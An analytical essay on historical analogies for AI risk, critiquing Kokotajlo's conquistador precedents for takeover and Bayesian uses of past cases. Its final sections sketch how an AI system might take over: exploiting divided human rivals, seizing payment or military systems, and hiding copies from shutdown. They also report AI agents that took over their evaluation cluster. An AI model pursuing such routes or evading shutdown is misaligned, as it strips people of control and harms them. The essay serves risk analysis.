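# What History Can Show About the Risks of Transformative Technology

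## How a past case can count as evidence

A precedent is a past case that someone cites as evidence about how a present or future case will turn out. Insurers and doctors routinely reason from precedents, usually from many cases that closely resemble one another. Debates about transformative technology, meaning technology that could change society as deeply as farming or industry did, have much less evidence to draw on. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, so predictions of how its arrival would go have to rely on theory or on the history of something else. People use that history in two opposed ways.

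The encounter argument draws on past meetings between parties of very unequal power, such as the European arrival in the Americas or the British settlement of Australia, where the weaker side lost land, independence and a great many lives. A superintelligence would be the stronger party in any meeting with humanity, so people who use the argument expect humanity to fare badly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, makes a related point by asking how often a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one.

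The track-record argument is that many earlier technologies turned out tolerably despite the fears they raised, so we should expect the same of AI. Societies adopted electricity and became richer, and many of the disasters that critics predicted from other inventions never happened. Even nuclear weapons, which many informed people expected to end civilisation, have not been used in war since 1945. People who make this argument ask anyone who expects worse from AI to explain why it should be different.

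### Columbus and the aliens

The best-known version of the encounter argument concerns extraterrestrials. In April 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking said in a Discovery Channel documentary that an alien visit "would be much as when Columbus landed in America", which had gone badly for the Native Americans (Heussner, 2010, *Stephen Hawking: Alien Contact Could Be Risky*, ABC News). Hawking thought advanced aliens might become nomads who conquer and colonise whatever planets they can reach. He made the Columbus comparison again in a 2016 documentary (National Geographic, 2018).

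Hawking made the comparison between alien contact and first contact between human cultures famous, but planners had reasoned this way for decades. The psychologist Albert Harrison recalled in The Psychologist that an early report on space policy urged research into what happens when different cultures first meet. Harrison calls this reasoning the "culture encounter model".

AI also came up early in this discussion. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) recounts how scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in 1971, spent an afternoon on whether AI might revolutionise or destroy the world. In 2014 Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek compared the approach of AI to the arrival of aliens in an article for The Independent. If a superior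 alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet it was treating AI in roughly that way. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) observed in *Intelligent Machines* that Hawking's warnings about aliens and AI, taken seriously, could imply that people should neither look for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines.

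Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist and archaeologist at York University in Toronto, distrusts using past cases as evidence. In *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), she asked whether historical contacts serve only as rhetorical illustrations or provide useful data about how people behave. By the time she wrote "Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented", her chapter in Vakoch's *Astrobiology, History, and Society* (2013), she thought comparisons with direct contact on Earth were likely to be useless, and possibly worse than useless.

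Her first argument concerns whether a comparison can be checked against its target. Astrobiologists study deserts on Earth to prepare for Mars, and a spacecraft sent there later shows whether the deserts were a good guide. Archaeologists who use the habits of living people to explain an ancient site can't make that check, because the behaviour they want to understand has vanished. No alien intelligence has been found so far, so a comparison can grow more elaborate for decades without any fact to correct it. AI lies somewhere between these situations. Researchers can examine existing systems and discard a comparison that fits them badly, but they have no superintelligence to examine, and they might learn that a comparison was wrong through serious harm caused by the first one.

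Denning also doubts that people know the source cases well enough to reason from them. In her account, the Old World prevailed over the New because epidemics caused a population collapse, and superior civilisation played no part. She traces popular errors to lopsided scholarship. In archaeological atlases of the 1970s and 1980s, at least half the coverage went to Europe and the Near East, 13.5% to the Americas and 10% to sub-Saharan Africa. The usual story also leaves out what came later. Denning told The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, that the word "genocide" fits what happened, but that many indigenous nations are very much alive, and that friendship and intermarriage followed the first turmoil.

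Michael Michaud, who wrote a book on contact with alien civilisations, noticed that optimists and pessimists each tend to choose the historical cases that suit them. There are enough cases to support both views. Denning recounts that in 1999 John Heilbron and colleagues pointed to China and Japan, which found contact with the West "wrenching" at first but later became economic powers. They also cited the highlands of New Guinea in the 1930s, where better medical care and colonial administration made contact much less deadly than in earlier centuries. Other scholars have set aside physical encounters because a radio signal seems more likely than a landing. Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley considered the passage of ancient Greek science into medieval Europe, but decided that it made translation look too easy and preferred the long struggle to decipher Maya inscriptions. Denning accepts that such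 cases fit better but doubts that they supply more than a rough outline.

Her last objection is that an analogy can harm the people in the source case. When an archaeologist uses the customs of present-day African foragers to explain a 30,000-year-old European site, readers come to think of those foragers as "Stone Age" people whose time has passed. Governments have used the same idea to justify resettling such groups by force. Retelling Columbus's arrival as the story of a doomed people carries some of the same risk.

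Denning would replace prediction with a plain admission of ignorance, on which she thinks any sensible policy has to rest. That is honest, but someone who must choose whether to beam a message into space, or whether to train a more powerful AI system, acts on some estimate of the danger even if she declines to state one. *History* (2018), a Cambridge University Press chapter on the discovery of alien life, opens with Michaud's remark that until real information about aliens arrives, there are only two methods, analogy with ourselves and probability based on human history and behaviour. The historian Adam Tooze sees a paradox here that applies well beyond SETI. In a talk described in The Ethics Centre's *Why we can't learn from our past and shouldn't try to*, he argued that people facing new dangers feel they can turn only to past experience.

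Denning's objections seriously weaken the claim that we can predict from the Columbus case how a new encounter would end. But a speaker may use a past case to support a more modest claim, and the objections are weaker against that.

### Four uses of a past case

In 2010, Denning asked whether a past case is an illustration or data. "Data" can mean at least three different things, and a case that fails as one can succeed as another.

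An illustration is a case that a speaker uses to make an idea clear. The message from the aliens in The Independent is an example. It never happened, and nobody could cite it as evidence about how AI will turn out, but it makes the lack of preparation vivid. An illustration only has to share the feature that the speaker wants to explain, because the support for the claim comes from other evidence or arguments. If an invented story would serve just as well as the case, the speaker is using the case as an illustration.

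An existence proof is a case that shows an outcome is possible, without showing how often it occurs. Anyone who offers one must establish that the case happened as described and that it is an instance of the disputed outcome. One case is enough, even if someone went looking for it, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. The Spanish conquests refute the claim that a few hundred strangers could never bring down an empire, and one false alarm refutes the claim that experts never raise them. But existence proofs are weak in these debates because hardly anybody claims that the disputed outcome is impossible. Most people who doubt that AI will bring catastrophe think it improbable, so showing that it is possible gives them little reason to change their minds.

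A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups a new case with to estimate its outcome, and the base rate is the share of those cases that had that outcome. This works adequately for some large events. According to a forecasting essay on Metaculus, wars, famines and pandemics have happened often enough for people to say with some confidence how frequent they are in various circumstances, while the hard questions concern things without precedent. Someone who uses a case this way has more to justify. They need a rule for membership that does not mention the outcome, a search that finds the cases that weaken their argument as well as those that support it, and a reason to think the new case belongs in the class. A list of ruined peoples gives no base rate, because it leaves out the peoples who met a stronger party and survived. This is selection on the outcome, which means choosing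 cases because they ended in the way the argument needs. A list of harmless inventions has the same fault, because it leaves out the harmful ones.

The remaining use treats a case as an example of a causal mechanism that may operate again. An engineer who works out why one bridge fell can warn the owners of another bridge of the same design without counting other bridges first. Someone who uses a case this way has to identify what caused the outcome, which normally means comparing the case with others where that cause was missing. She must also show that the cause will be present next time and that nothing new will block it. If she can, one case may be stronger evidence than a long tally of cases.

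Hawking's brief remarks on aliens contain more than one of these uses. He said that people need only look at themselves to see how intelligent life might become "something we wouldn't want to meet". That is a fair existence proof, with humanity as the dangerous species. His claim that the outcome *would* be much as it was with Columbus is a forecast, which needs either a base rate or a mechanism. He sketched a mechanism in the passage that The Walrus quotes, where alien nomads have used up their home planet's resources and go looking for others. The weaker party suffers because the stronger one wants the resources where it lives.

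Denning's epidemics are a rival explanation to competition for resources, and the choice between them affects what the case can show about AI. Machines don't carry smallpox, so if disease alone decided the fate of the Americas, the case gives no support to a prediction about AI, whatever the death toll. But a machine might well have a use for land, energy or materials that people also need, so if competition for resources was a major cause, part of the case applies to AI. Denning favors disease without qualification. The conquests of Mexico and Peru are a better test of that claim than Columbus's landfall, because infection, steel and local allies all played some part in them.

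### How far a cited case should move a listener

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance to the claim that meeting a superintelligence would go badly for humanity, and a speaker then cites a terrible encounter from history. The listener estimates that the speaker would cite such a case with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, since history has many terrible encounters to cite either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

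In 100 debates like this one, the claim would be true in 20, and the speaker would cite a case in 18 of those. It would be false in the other 80, and he would cite a case in 48 of those. The listener would therefore hear a case in 66 debates, and the claim would be true in 18 of them, or about 27%. Odds give the same result more quickly, since prior odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 1.5 give 1.5 to 4. Hearing a case thus moves her estimate from 20% to about 27%, a real shift but a smaller one than a vivid story tends to produce.

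If the speaker has a 0.9 probability of finding such a case whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1. The listener hears a case in 90 debates out of 100, and the claim is true in 18 of those 90, so her estimate stays at 20%. If the probability of finding a case were only 0.1 when the claim is false, her estimate would rise to 69%. A case's strength as evidence depends on how hard it would have been to produce one like it if the claim were wrong, not on how horrifying it is.

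Columbus's voyage is a very easy example to cite. In April 2008, two years before the documentary, Hawking gave a lecture at George Washington University for NASA's fiftieth anniversary, which The Hindu's *A cosmic insight from Stephen Hawking* (2008) reported. He used the voyage of 1492 to encourage his audience, likening people who oppose spending on space to those who had dismissed Columbus's crossing as a waste of money, according to *Primitive Alien Life May Exist, Stephen Hawking Says*. His two uses of the example are consistent, because the crossing could be a triumph for Spain and a catastrophe for the people on the other shore. But if people can cite the voyage in favor of both exploring space and avoiding notice, it has a likelihood ratio near 1 until somebody explains which party humanity resembles in the new case, and why.

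Adding more examples helps less than one might expect. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise the listener's probability from 20% to roughly 65%. But five cases that one speaker has picked from a large stock are far from independent. After the first, the others mostly show her that the stock is large. She would learn more from a case drawn at random from a list compiled without regard to outcomes, because the outcome could then surprise her.

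### Counting cases

Where a fair list exists, the simplest way to turn it into a forecast is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts its probability on the next trial at

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

With no trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2 for a catastrophe. After ten technologies and no catastrophe, it gives 1/12, or about 8%, for a catastrophe with the eleventh. After a hundred, it gives 1/102, just under 1%. Ten good outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, at least for someone who knew nothing else beforehand.

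The formula follows from three assumptions. First, the outcome has the same fixed but unknown chance *p* of occurring on every trial. Second, the trials are independent, so someone who knew *p* would learn nothing about one trial from the result of another. Third, before the first trial, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which mathematicians call a uniform prior. For a given *p*, the probability of a particular sequence of *s* occurrences and *n* − *s* non-occurrences is p^s(1 − p)^(n − s). Averaging all possible values of *p*, each weighted by this probability, gives (s + 1)/(n + 2).

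Each assumption can fail in the cases that people cite about AI. Technologies differ in how much damage they can do, so a record of weak ones is a poor guide to a strong one. Conquests are not independent when a later commander copies an earlier one. The uniform prior implies a 50% chance of catastrophe before any technology has been tried, which many people would reject. Someone might instead start at 1% and hold that estimate about as firmly as if she had already seen 98 harmless trials. After ten more harmless trials, her estimate would be 1/110, or 0.9%, while Laplace's rule would give 8%. With so few cases, much of the answer depends on the starting estimate.

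Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands the principle that governs days and seasons. When people know the mechanism behind an event, that knowledge should carry more weight than the number of past cases.

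Using the rule of succession also requires deciding which trials to count, which can be harder than the calculation. Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the rule doesn't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether the 8:14 train will be late on a snowy Monday. Over the past year the train was late on 25 of 250 working days, so the rule gives about 10%. It was late on 10 of 50 Mondays, which gives 21%. It was late on 3 of the 5 days with snow, which gives 57%. There was one snowy Monday, and the train ran on time, which gives 33%.

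All four figures come from the same accurate records. The wide class has many cases, most of them unlike this morning, and the narrow class has only one, which matches exactly. People who forecast AI face the same choice with fewer records, and those who classify it as an invention arrive at very different numbers from those who classify it as an encounter with a stronger party. The commuter can at least ask someone who works on the line how snow affects the points and whether the heaters are on, which may help her decide which of the four figures to trust.

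## The conquests of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean ports

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) made the encounter argument more precisely than Hawking's remark about Columbus. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, asked how a few hundred Europeans took control of empires of millions of people, and whether an AI system could do something similar. He warned that he was not a historian, and he had read little beyond Wikipedia when he wrote. Most of his figures agree with historians' figures, but some of the exceptions affect his argument.

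### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannon and 13 horses, by Kokotajlo's count. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition, remembered 508 soldiers, about a hundred sailors and 16 horses. The governor of Cuba had withdrawn his permission for the voyage, so Cortés faced arrest if he went home with nothing. He disabled his ships to stop his men from leaving and marched on Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztec empire.

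On the way he fought the Tlaxcalans, an independent people whom the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from trade, then allied with them in September 1519. Kokotajlo places this alliance almost a year later and describes Tlaxcala as a city whose people were thinking of rebelling. In fact, Cortés already had several thousand Tlaxcalan warriors with him when he first entered the capital in November 1519. He could negotiate with the Tlaxcalans only because he had two interpreters. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard, had learned Maya, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

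Cortés told his king that he soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled the city through him, and Kokotajlo repeats this. The historian Matthew Restall doubts this account in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). He argues that Moctezuma kept governing for months with the Spaniards as his guests, and that Cortés, who needed a royal pardon, had good reason to exaggerate.

In the spring of 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with orders to arrest Cortés and a force about twice the size of his. Cortés left a garrison in the capital, surprised Narváez at night and recruited the defeated soldiers. While he was away, his garrison massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in disputed circumstances, and on the night of 30 June Cortés fought his way out, losing several hundred Spaniards and many more Tlaxcalans.

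The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Smallpox had arrived with Narváez's fleet, and that autumn it reached Tenochtitlan, where it killed Moctezuma's successor and a large part of the population. Cortés returned in May 1521 with 13 boats and about 1,000 Spaniards. Kokotajlo estimates that he also had 80,000 to 200,000 native allies and faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Historians give similar numbers, although the estimates for the native armies are rough. The city fell in August after a siege of about eleven weeks. If the estimates are right, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took it.

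### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Francisco Pizarro had 168 men with him when he met the Inca emperor in 1532. The number is reliable because James Lockhart compiled biographies of the men in *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972). Some years earlier, an epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and two of Huayna Capac's other sons had then fought a civil war over the succession. Historians have usually identified the disease as smallpox, although Robert McCaa and colleagues questioned the diagnosis in 2004.

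Atahualpa had just won that war when Pizarro, who claimed to come in peace, invited him to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca. The Spaniards hid in the buildings around the square and attacked when Atahualpa arrived with several thousand lightly armed attendants. Men with swords, many on horseback, did most of the killing. Kokotajlo credits a volley of gunfire, but the Spaniards had very few guns. Atahualpa's army was camped nearby and did not attack while Pizarro held him captive.

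Pizarro gave orders through the captive emperor, collected a huge ransom for him, and then killed him. He took the capital, Cuzco, with help from Inca factions and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, so the conquest took forty years, even though Pizarro had seized the emperor in an afternoon.

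### The Indian Ocean, 1506 to 1515

Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to control the Indian Ocean's trade. Portuguese ships had first reached India in 1498, and by 1506 he and his king planned to seize the ports that commanded this trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, and Malacca, on the strait that leads towards China, in 1511. Kokotajlo notes that local allies helped him but plague and civil war did not, and that his enemies had more cannon in several battles.

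The most serious factual error in Kokotajlo's essay is the claim that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. In March of that year he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, with more than a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but their scaling ladders broke under the weight of the men and he had to withdraw. He gained firm control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Portugal never won a lasting hold on Aden, so merchants could still carry pepper up the Red Sea to Egypt. The historian Frederic Lane found that by the 1560s this route was carrying about as much as it had before the Portuguese arrived. Albuquerque's capture of several rich ports with a small force was remarkable, but he did not shut everyone else out of the trade.

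### What the conquests are supposed to show

Kokotajlo claims that a small force can occasionally take over large parts of the world in a short time, even if it holds a tiny share of the world's resources, knows very little about its target at the start, and fights among itself. In his view, the force needs only slightly better technology and slightly more skill in strategy and diplomacy than its opponents. He infers that a takeover by a small AI, "in mildly favorable circumstances", is less implausible than people sometimes think. He does not claim that small forces usually win, and he says that a set of historical cases proves nothing about AI.

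In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo said he wanted to refute an argument he had heard from people including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, that an entity would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. On that view, the entity must either start out as something like a great power or grow much faster than everyone else. A single counterexample might refute this view, so one example matters more here than in most debates about AI.

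The conquest of Mexico contradicts the view that a conqueror must start with more power than its target, but it fits the view that the stronger side wins. Cortés did not start with more power than the Aztec empire. By the summer of 1521, though, he was part of an alliance about as large as the army defending Tenochtitlan, and it also had steel, horses and armed boats on the lake. He won after helping to assemble a stronger side, mostly from other people's soldiers. The case shows that a small party can win using power it does not own, but it does not show that such a party can beat a much stronger side that stays united.

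Kokotajlo attributes the victories to technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. To show that technology was not enough, he imagines that Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them, and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He attributes the cunning to experience rather than exceptional talent, since it would be odd for one small region to produce so much talent at once. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had never dealt with such visitors.

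Restall supports part of this. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that the moves that made Cortés famous, such as seizing a ruler and looking for local allies, had become routine among Spaniards in the Caribbean, so he was not the strategic genius of legend. This is evidence that Cortés drew on experience rather than unusual cunning. But the thought experiment has another possible answer. Five hundred local warriors would have belonged to a city with old enemies, who might have refused to follow them. The Spaniards belonged to no local faction, which may have made it easier for rival cities to fight alongside them.

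Kokotajlo also claims that the conquerors started with very little information, but Cortés had more than this suggests. Spanish expeditions had explored the same coast in 1517 and 1518, and Cortés had veterans of both with him. He knew little about the interior until he had interpreters, and then he learned quickly from the empire's enemies.

### The dispute about disease

Soon after the essay appeared, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. Drawing on writers such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, Barnett argued that Old World diseases destroyed the American empires, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases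 Europeans carried, while malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine.

Barnett agreed that small groups with modest advantages have sometimes taken over large regions, but denied that such advantages are often enough by themselves. If disease decided the outcome, then the conquests are evidence of the danger of epidemics, and he suggested that people worried about AI should study whether it could engineer one.

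Kokotajlo replied that disease gave Albuquerque no advantage, so it could not explain the whole pattern. He added that even if an epidemic had cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, the Spaniards would still have faced enormous odds. By his rough numbers, a force that seemed able to take over a region 10,000 times its size would instead have taken over one 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising.

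Much of the disagreement was about how much power a society loses when 90% of its people die. Kokotajlo treated it as a tenfold loss. Barnett thought that such a society has hardly any organisation left, so its power falls much further than its population. Kokotajlo later said that the first epidemics had killed closer to half the population, and he compared them with the Black Death, which killed a similar share of Europeans without letting small bands of adventurers take over their governments. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because no immune outsiders with better weapons arrived in Europe in 1348.

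Kokotajlo at first added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to the essay. After reading several long histories, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct. His reading included Charles Mann's *1493* and William Prescott's histories of the two conquests, which date from the 1840s and rely heavily on Spanish accounts. Prescott wrote long before historians made much use of records native people left in their own languages, so the reading was a weaker check on Kokotajlo's claims than its length suggests.

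The order of events in Mexico helps to settle part of the dispute, because disease cannot explain Cortés's early successes. He had won over the Tlaxcalans, entered the capital and gained access to the emperor before anyone there had smallpox. But the Spaniards then had to flee for their lives. They won the war the following year, after the epidemic had killed a second emperor and many of his soldiers. It also killed allied rulers, and Cortés gained influence when their peoples asked him to help settle who should succeed them. The epidemic may well have decided the war, by helping Cortés and his allies against the emperor and his.

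In Peru, the epidemic led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Without the epidemic, he would probably have met a secure emperor with a loyal court. Kokotajlo can fairly answer that civil wars often happen without an epidemic, but an invader still has to arrive during one of these wars. The caveat about chaos and disruption therefore suits Peru very well, and Kokotajlo probably should have kept it. The Amazon offers better evidence of how many people disease killed in other first contacts, and of how much medical care changed the toll, because observers there counted the dead.

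### Allies and the size of the advantage

In recent decades, historians have paid much more attention to the Spaniards' native allies. In *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994), Ross Hassig explains that Spanish cannon, crossbows and horsemen could break an enemy formation more easily than native warriors could, but there were too few Spaniards to exploit the gap, so thousands of native warriors attacked through it. He also argues that native leaders joined for their own reasons and that Mesoamerican politics shaped the war as much as Spanish plans did. In Texcoco, one of the three cities that had ruled the empire together, a prince who had lost a struggle for the throne brought his followers over to Cortés.

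Restall calls the old neglect of these soldiers, and of the Africans who also fought on the Spanish side, the myth of the white conquistador. He attributes the outcome mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, especially swords. *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), a collection edited by Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk, shows that after Tenochtitlan fell, Tlaxcalans and other allies fought in Guatemala and elsewhere, often in far larger numbers than the Spaniards. In Peru, the Huanca supplied Pizarro with food, porters and soldiers. They kept careful records of this aid on knotted cords and later presented the accounts to a Spanish court to claim a reward.

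Kokotajlo emphasizes the Spaniards' allies and says that diplomacy won them over. But the alliance he credits to Spanish cunning was partly Tlaxcalan policy. The Tlaxcalans had an enemy next door, and using the newly arrived Spaniards against it was reasonable given what they knew. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies. Tlaxcala did lose its independence, but it kept its own council and won exemptions from some of the burdens that Spain placed on others. For several decades its leaders could believe they had chosen well. A warning drawn from this case should allow for the possibility that some of those who help with a takeover benefit from it.

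In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over other peoples before the late eighteenth century. He disputes the view, once held by many historians, that Europe expanded because of a "military revolution", in which competition at home produced large drilled armies, heavy artillery and modern fortresses that other societies could not match. The men who went overseas did so in small private bands or companies, and they fought unlike the armies in that theory. In Asia they survived by deferring to powerful rulers and taking things those rulers cared little about. The Mughal emperors, for example, drew their wealth from land and could tolerate a few foreigners who taxed shipping. Sharman attributes European success in the Americas mostly to disease and native allies.

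Sharman's evidence partly supports Kokotajlo, whose argument also needs the technological edge to be small, but it weakens his argument about Albuquerque. If the great land powers had little interest in the sea, then holding some ports against them is poor evidence that a small force could take what they would fight hard to keep. Malacca is a better case for Kokotajlo, because it was a rich city-state with its own ruler, for whom losing it was a disaster.

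Some military historians think the Spanish edge in the Americas was large, which poses a different problem for Kokotajlo's argument. John Guilmartin argued in 1991 that horses, steel weapons and close formations gave the Spanish an overwhelming advantage over the Incas in open battle. Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient warfare, has suggested that a Roman or Han Chinese army could have had many of the same advantages if it had been able to cross the ocean. The technology that decided these battles was entirely new to Peru, though it was old in Europe and Asia. Sharman can therefore still be right that Europeans had no such lead over the Ottomans or the Chinese.

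The Spaniards had a large lead in weapons over their American opponents, and the Portuguese had ships that few fleets in the Indian Ocean could beat in a gun battle. Both then used local allies and quarrels to turn a lead in one area into control over others. These cases support Kokotajlo's claim that a small party need not be stronger in every way, but they give less support than he thought to his claim that the edge can be modest.

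### The expeditions that failed

Choosing three famous conquerors from all of history is open to the objection that they were chosen because they succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that three such victories from one small region and period could hardly be a coincidence. He also argued that the conquistadors did not have many failures to count, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and the Indian Ocean had no counterpart where the Portuguese might have failed. He had also not heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began the essay. He had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a similar story would exist, and went looking for one.

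Kokotajlo's prediction provides some evidence, because his search could have found nothing. But he was looking for a success in a period with many expeditions, so he was likely to find one. The cases are also not independent if Pizarro won partly by copying Cortés, as Kokotajlo himself says.

Several other Spanish expeditions failed. Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed on the same stretch of Mexican coast in 1517, two years before Cortés, and lost about half of his 110 men to a Maya attack. He died of his wounds soon after he returned to Cuba. Pizarro turned back from two voyages down the Pacific coast before the one that succeeded. Francisco de Montejo needed three campaigns over almost twenty years to establish Spanish rule in the north of Yucatán, and Spain did not take the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

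North America provides the closest comparisons. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 and led about 300 men inland in search of another rich empire. He lost touch with his ships, found little food and made enemies of the people he met. Only four of the men he led inland reached Mexico, eight years later. Hernando de Soto made another attempt in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and used the same method, seizing chiefs and forcing their people to supply him. He won battles, with heavy losses, and wandered for three years without finding anything he could rule. He died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually escaped to Mexico.

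De Soto had steel, horses, more soldiers than Pizarro and first-hand experience of Atahualpa's capture, but he did worse than Pizarro, so technology and experience were not enough. The region had many separate chiefdoms, some of them powerful, but no emperor whose capture would paralyse the rest and no network of tribute for an invader to take over. In this respect, it was harder to conquer than an empire with a single ruler and resentful subjects.

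The Portuguese also suffered defeats. At Calicut, in southern India, the defenders routed a Portuguese landing in January 1510, killed its commander and wounded Albuquerque. Three years later he lost again at Aden, where a well-defended wall stopped a force about the size of the one that had taken Malacca. In 1521 a Ming fleet drove Portuguese ships from an anchorage near the Pearl River in southern China, and in 1522 it beat a second squadron and captured two ships. Chinese officials soon had Portuguese cannon copied. Portuguese merchants settled at Macau in the 1550s with official permission and paid rent.

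Historians have not agreed on a full list of Iberian expeditions from which to calculate a success rate, and hand-picked failures are no better a sample than hand-picked victories. These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's central claim, which is only that such conquests are occasionally possible. But they contradict his suggestion that the conquistadors had few failures, which was his main defence against the charge of cherry-picking. The failures are more useful as clues to why some expeditions succeeded. The same kind of men with the same equipment won where they could capture a central power or recruit its enemies, and did much worse where they could do neither or where a large state fought back and learned quickly.

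### What an AI system would need to share

The comparison was still in use in November 2026, when The New York Sun reported that Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had said people should compare the arrival of misaligned superintelligence (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) to the European colonisation of the Americas. As the newspaper paraphrased him, his comparison is broader than Kokotajlo's. Colonisation lasted for centuries and brought millions of settlers, and a superintelligence would by definition have a very large advantage, whereas Kokotajlo was trying to show that a much weaker system might be enough.

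*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, adds the example of the Normans, who started from a small base and gained lasting control of larger and older societies. Their success makes it harder to explain such conquests solely by the circumstances of sixteenth-century Iberia. But the Normans are also an example drawn from successful conquerors, so they add little until someone shows which of their advantages an AI system would have.

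The most important feature of the Mexican case is that the Spaniards' opponents were divided. To take power in the same way, an AI system would need people who hope to gain by working with it and who fear one another more than they fear the system. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which humans with AI advisers fight other humans, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. This part of the mechanism applies fairly easily to AI, since companies and governments already compete to use it against their rivals. A government that believed its enemy was about to gain a decisive lead might accept help it could not fully check, as Tlaxcala did.

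Cortés and Pizarro each got close to an emperor because he thought it safer or more useful to receive them than to kill them. Someone who wants an AI system's help may give it access to money, computers and confidential plans from the start, so it might not need to persuade a ruler to receive it. Capturing a leader, as both men did, would achieve less in a country where officials can replace that leader by following known rules. A closer modern equivalent might be controlling something that many people depend on at once, such as the computer systems behind payments or military communications.

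An advantage must also last long enough to use. By 1536 Inca commanders had learned to ambush horsemen in narrow valleys, and the Ming copied foreign guns within a few years. The Aztecs also adapted during the siege, but they had little time. An AI system would have to act before people understood its methods, or improve faster than they could respond, and it might manage either. The conquistadors also had experience that their opponents lacked, but an AI system would be in nearly the opposite position. No AI system has taken over a country before, while the people it faced could read about Cortés. Kokotajlo admits that AI lacks this experience and suggests that greater intelligence could make up for it. That is possible, but the conquests cannot confirm it, because by his own account the Spaniards won through experience and were not more intelligent than the people they defeated.

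The number of attackers may be the least important part of the comparison. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as advantages the systems might have. Christiano was one of the people whose view Kokotajlo set out to answer in 2020. The danger Christiano describes does not depend on a small force beating a big one. If he is right about the numbers, the systems would be closer in number to a whole population than to Pizarro's 168 men.

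To take over, AI systems would need the will to do it and some way of acting together. The conquistadors wanted gold and land badly enough to risk death, and they stayed on the same side against the Aztecs and Incas even while they fought each other. Before he left Cuba, Cortés already saw the people he would meet as obstacles to overcome and wanted to take over completely. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation, in an attack that also reached the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but says it lacked two main things: the view that humans were obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely.

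An AI system would also have to survive its first defeat. After the Aztecs drove Cortés out in 1520, the Tlaxcalans fed and sheltered his men for months, and ships brought fresh soldiers, horses and gunpowder. An AI system depends on chips and electricity that people supply and could shut off, while the Aztecs had no comparable way to disable Cortés's army. Christiano argues that shutting such a system down would be harder than it sounds. To have a refuge like Cortés's, the system would need copies running on machines that its opponents could not find, or people who controlled the machines and wanted to keep them on.

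## First contacts in the Amazon

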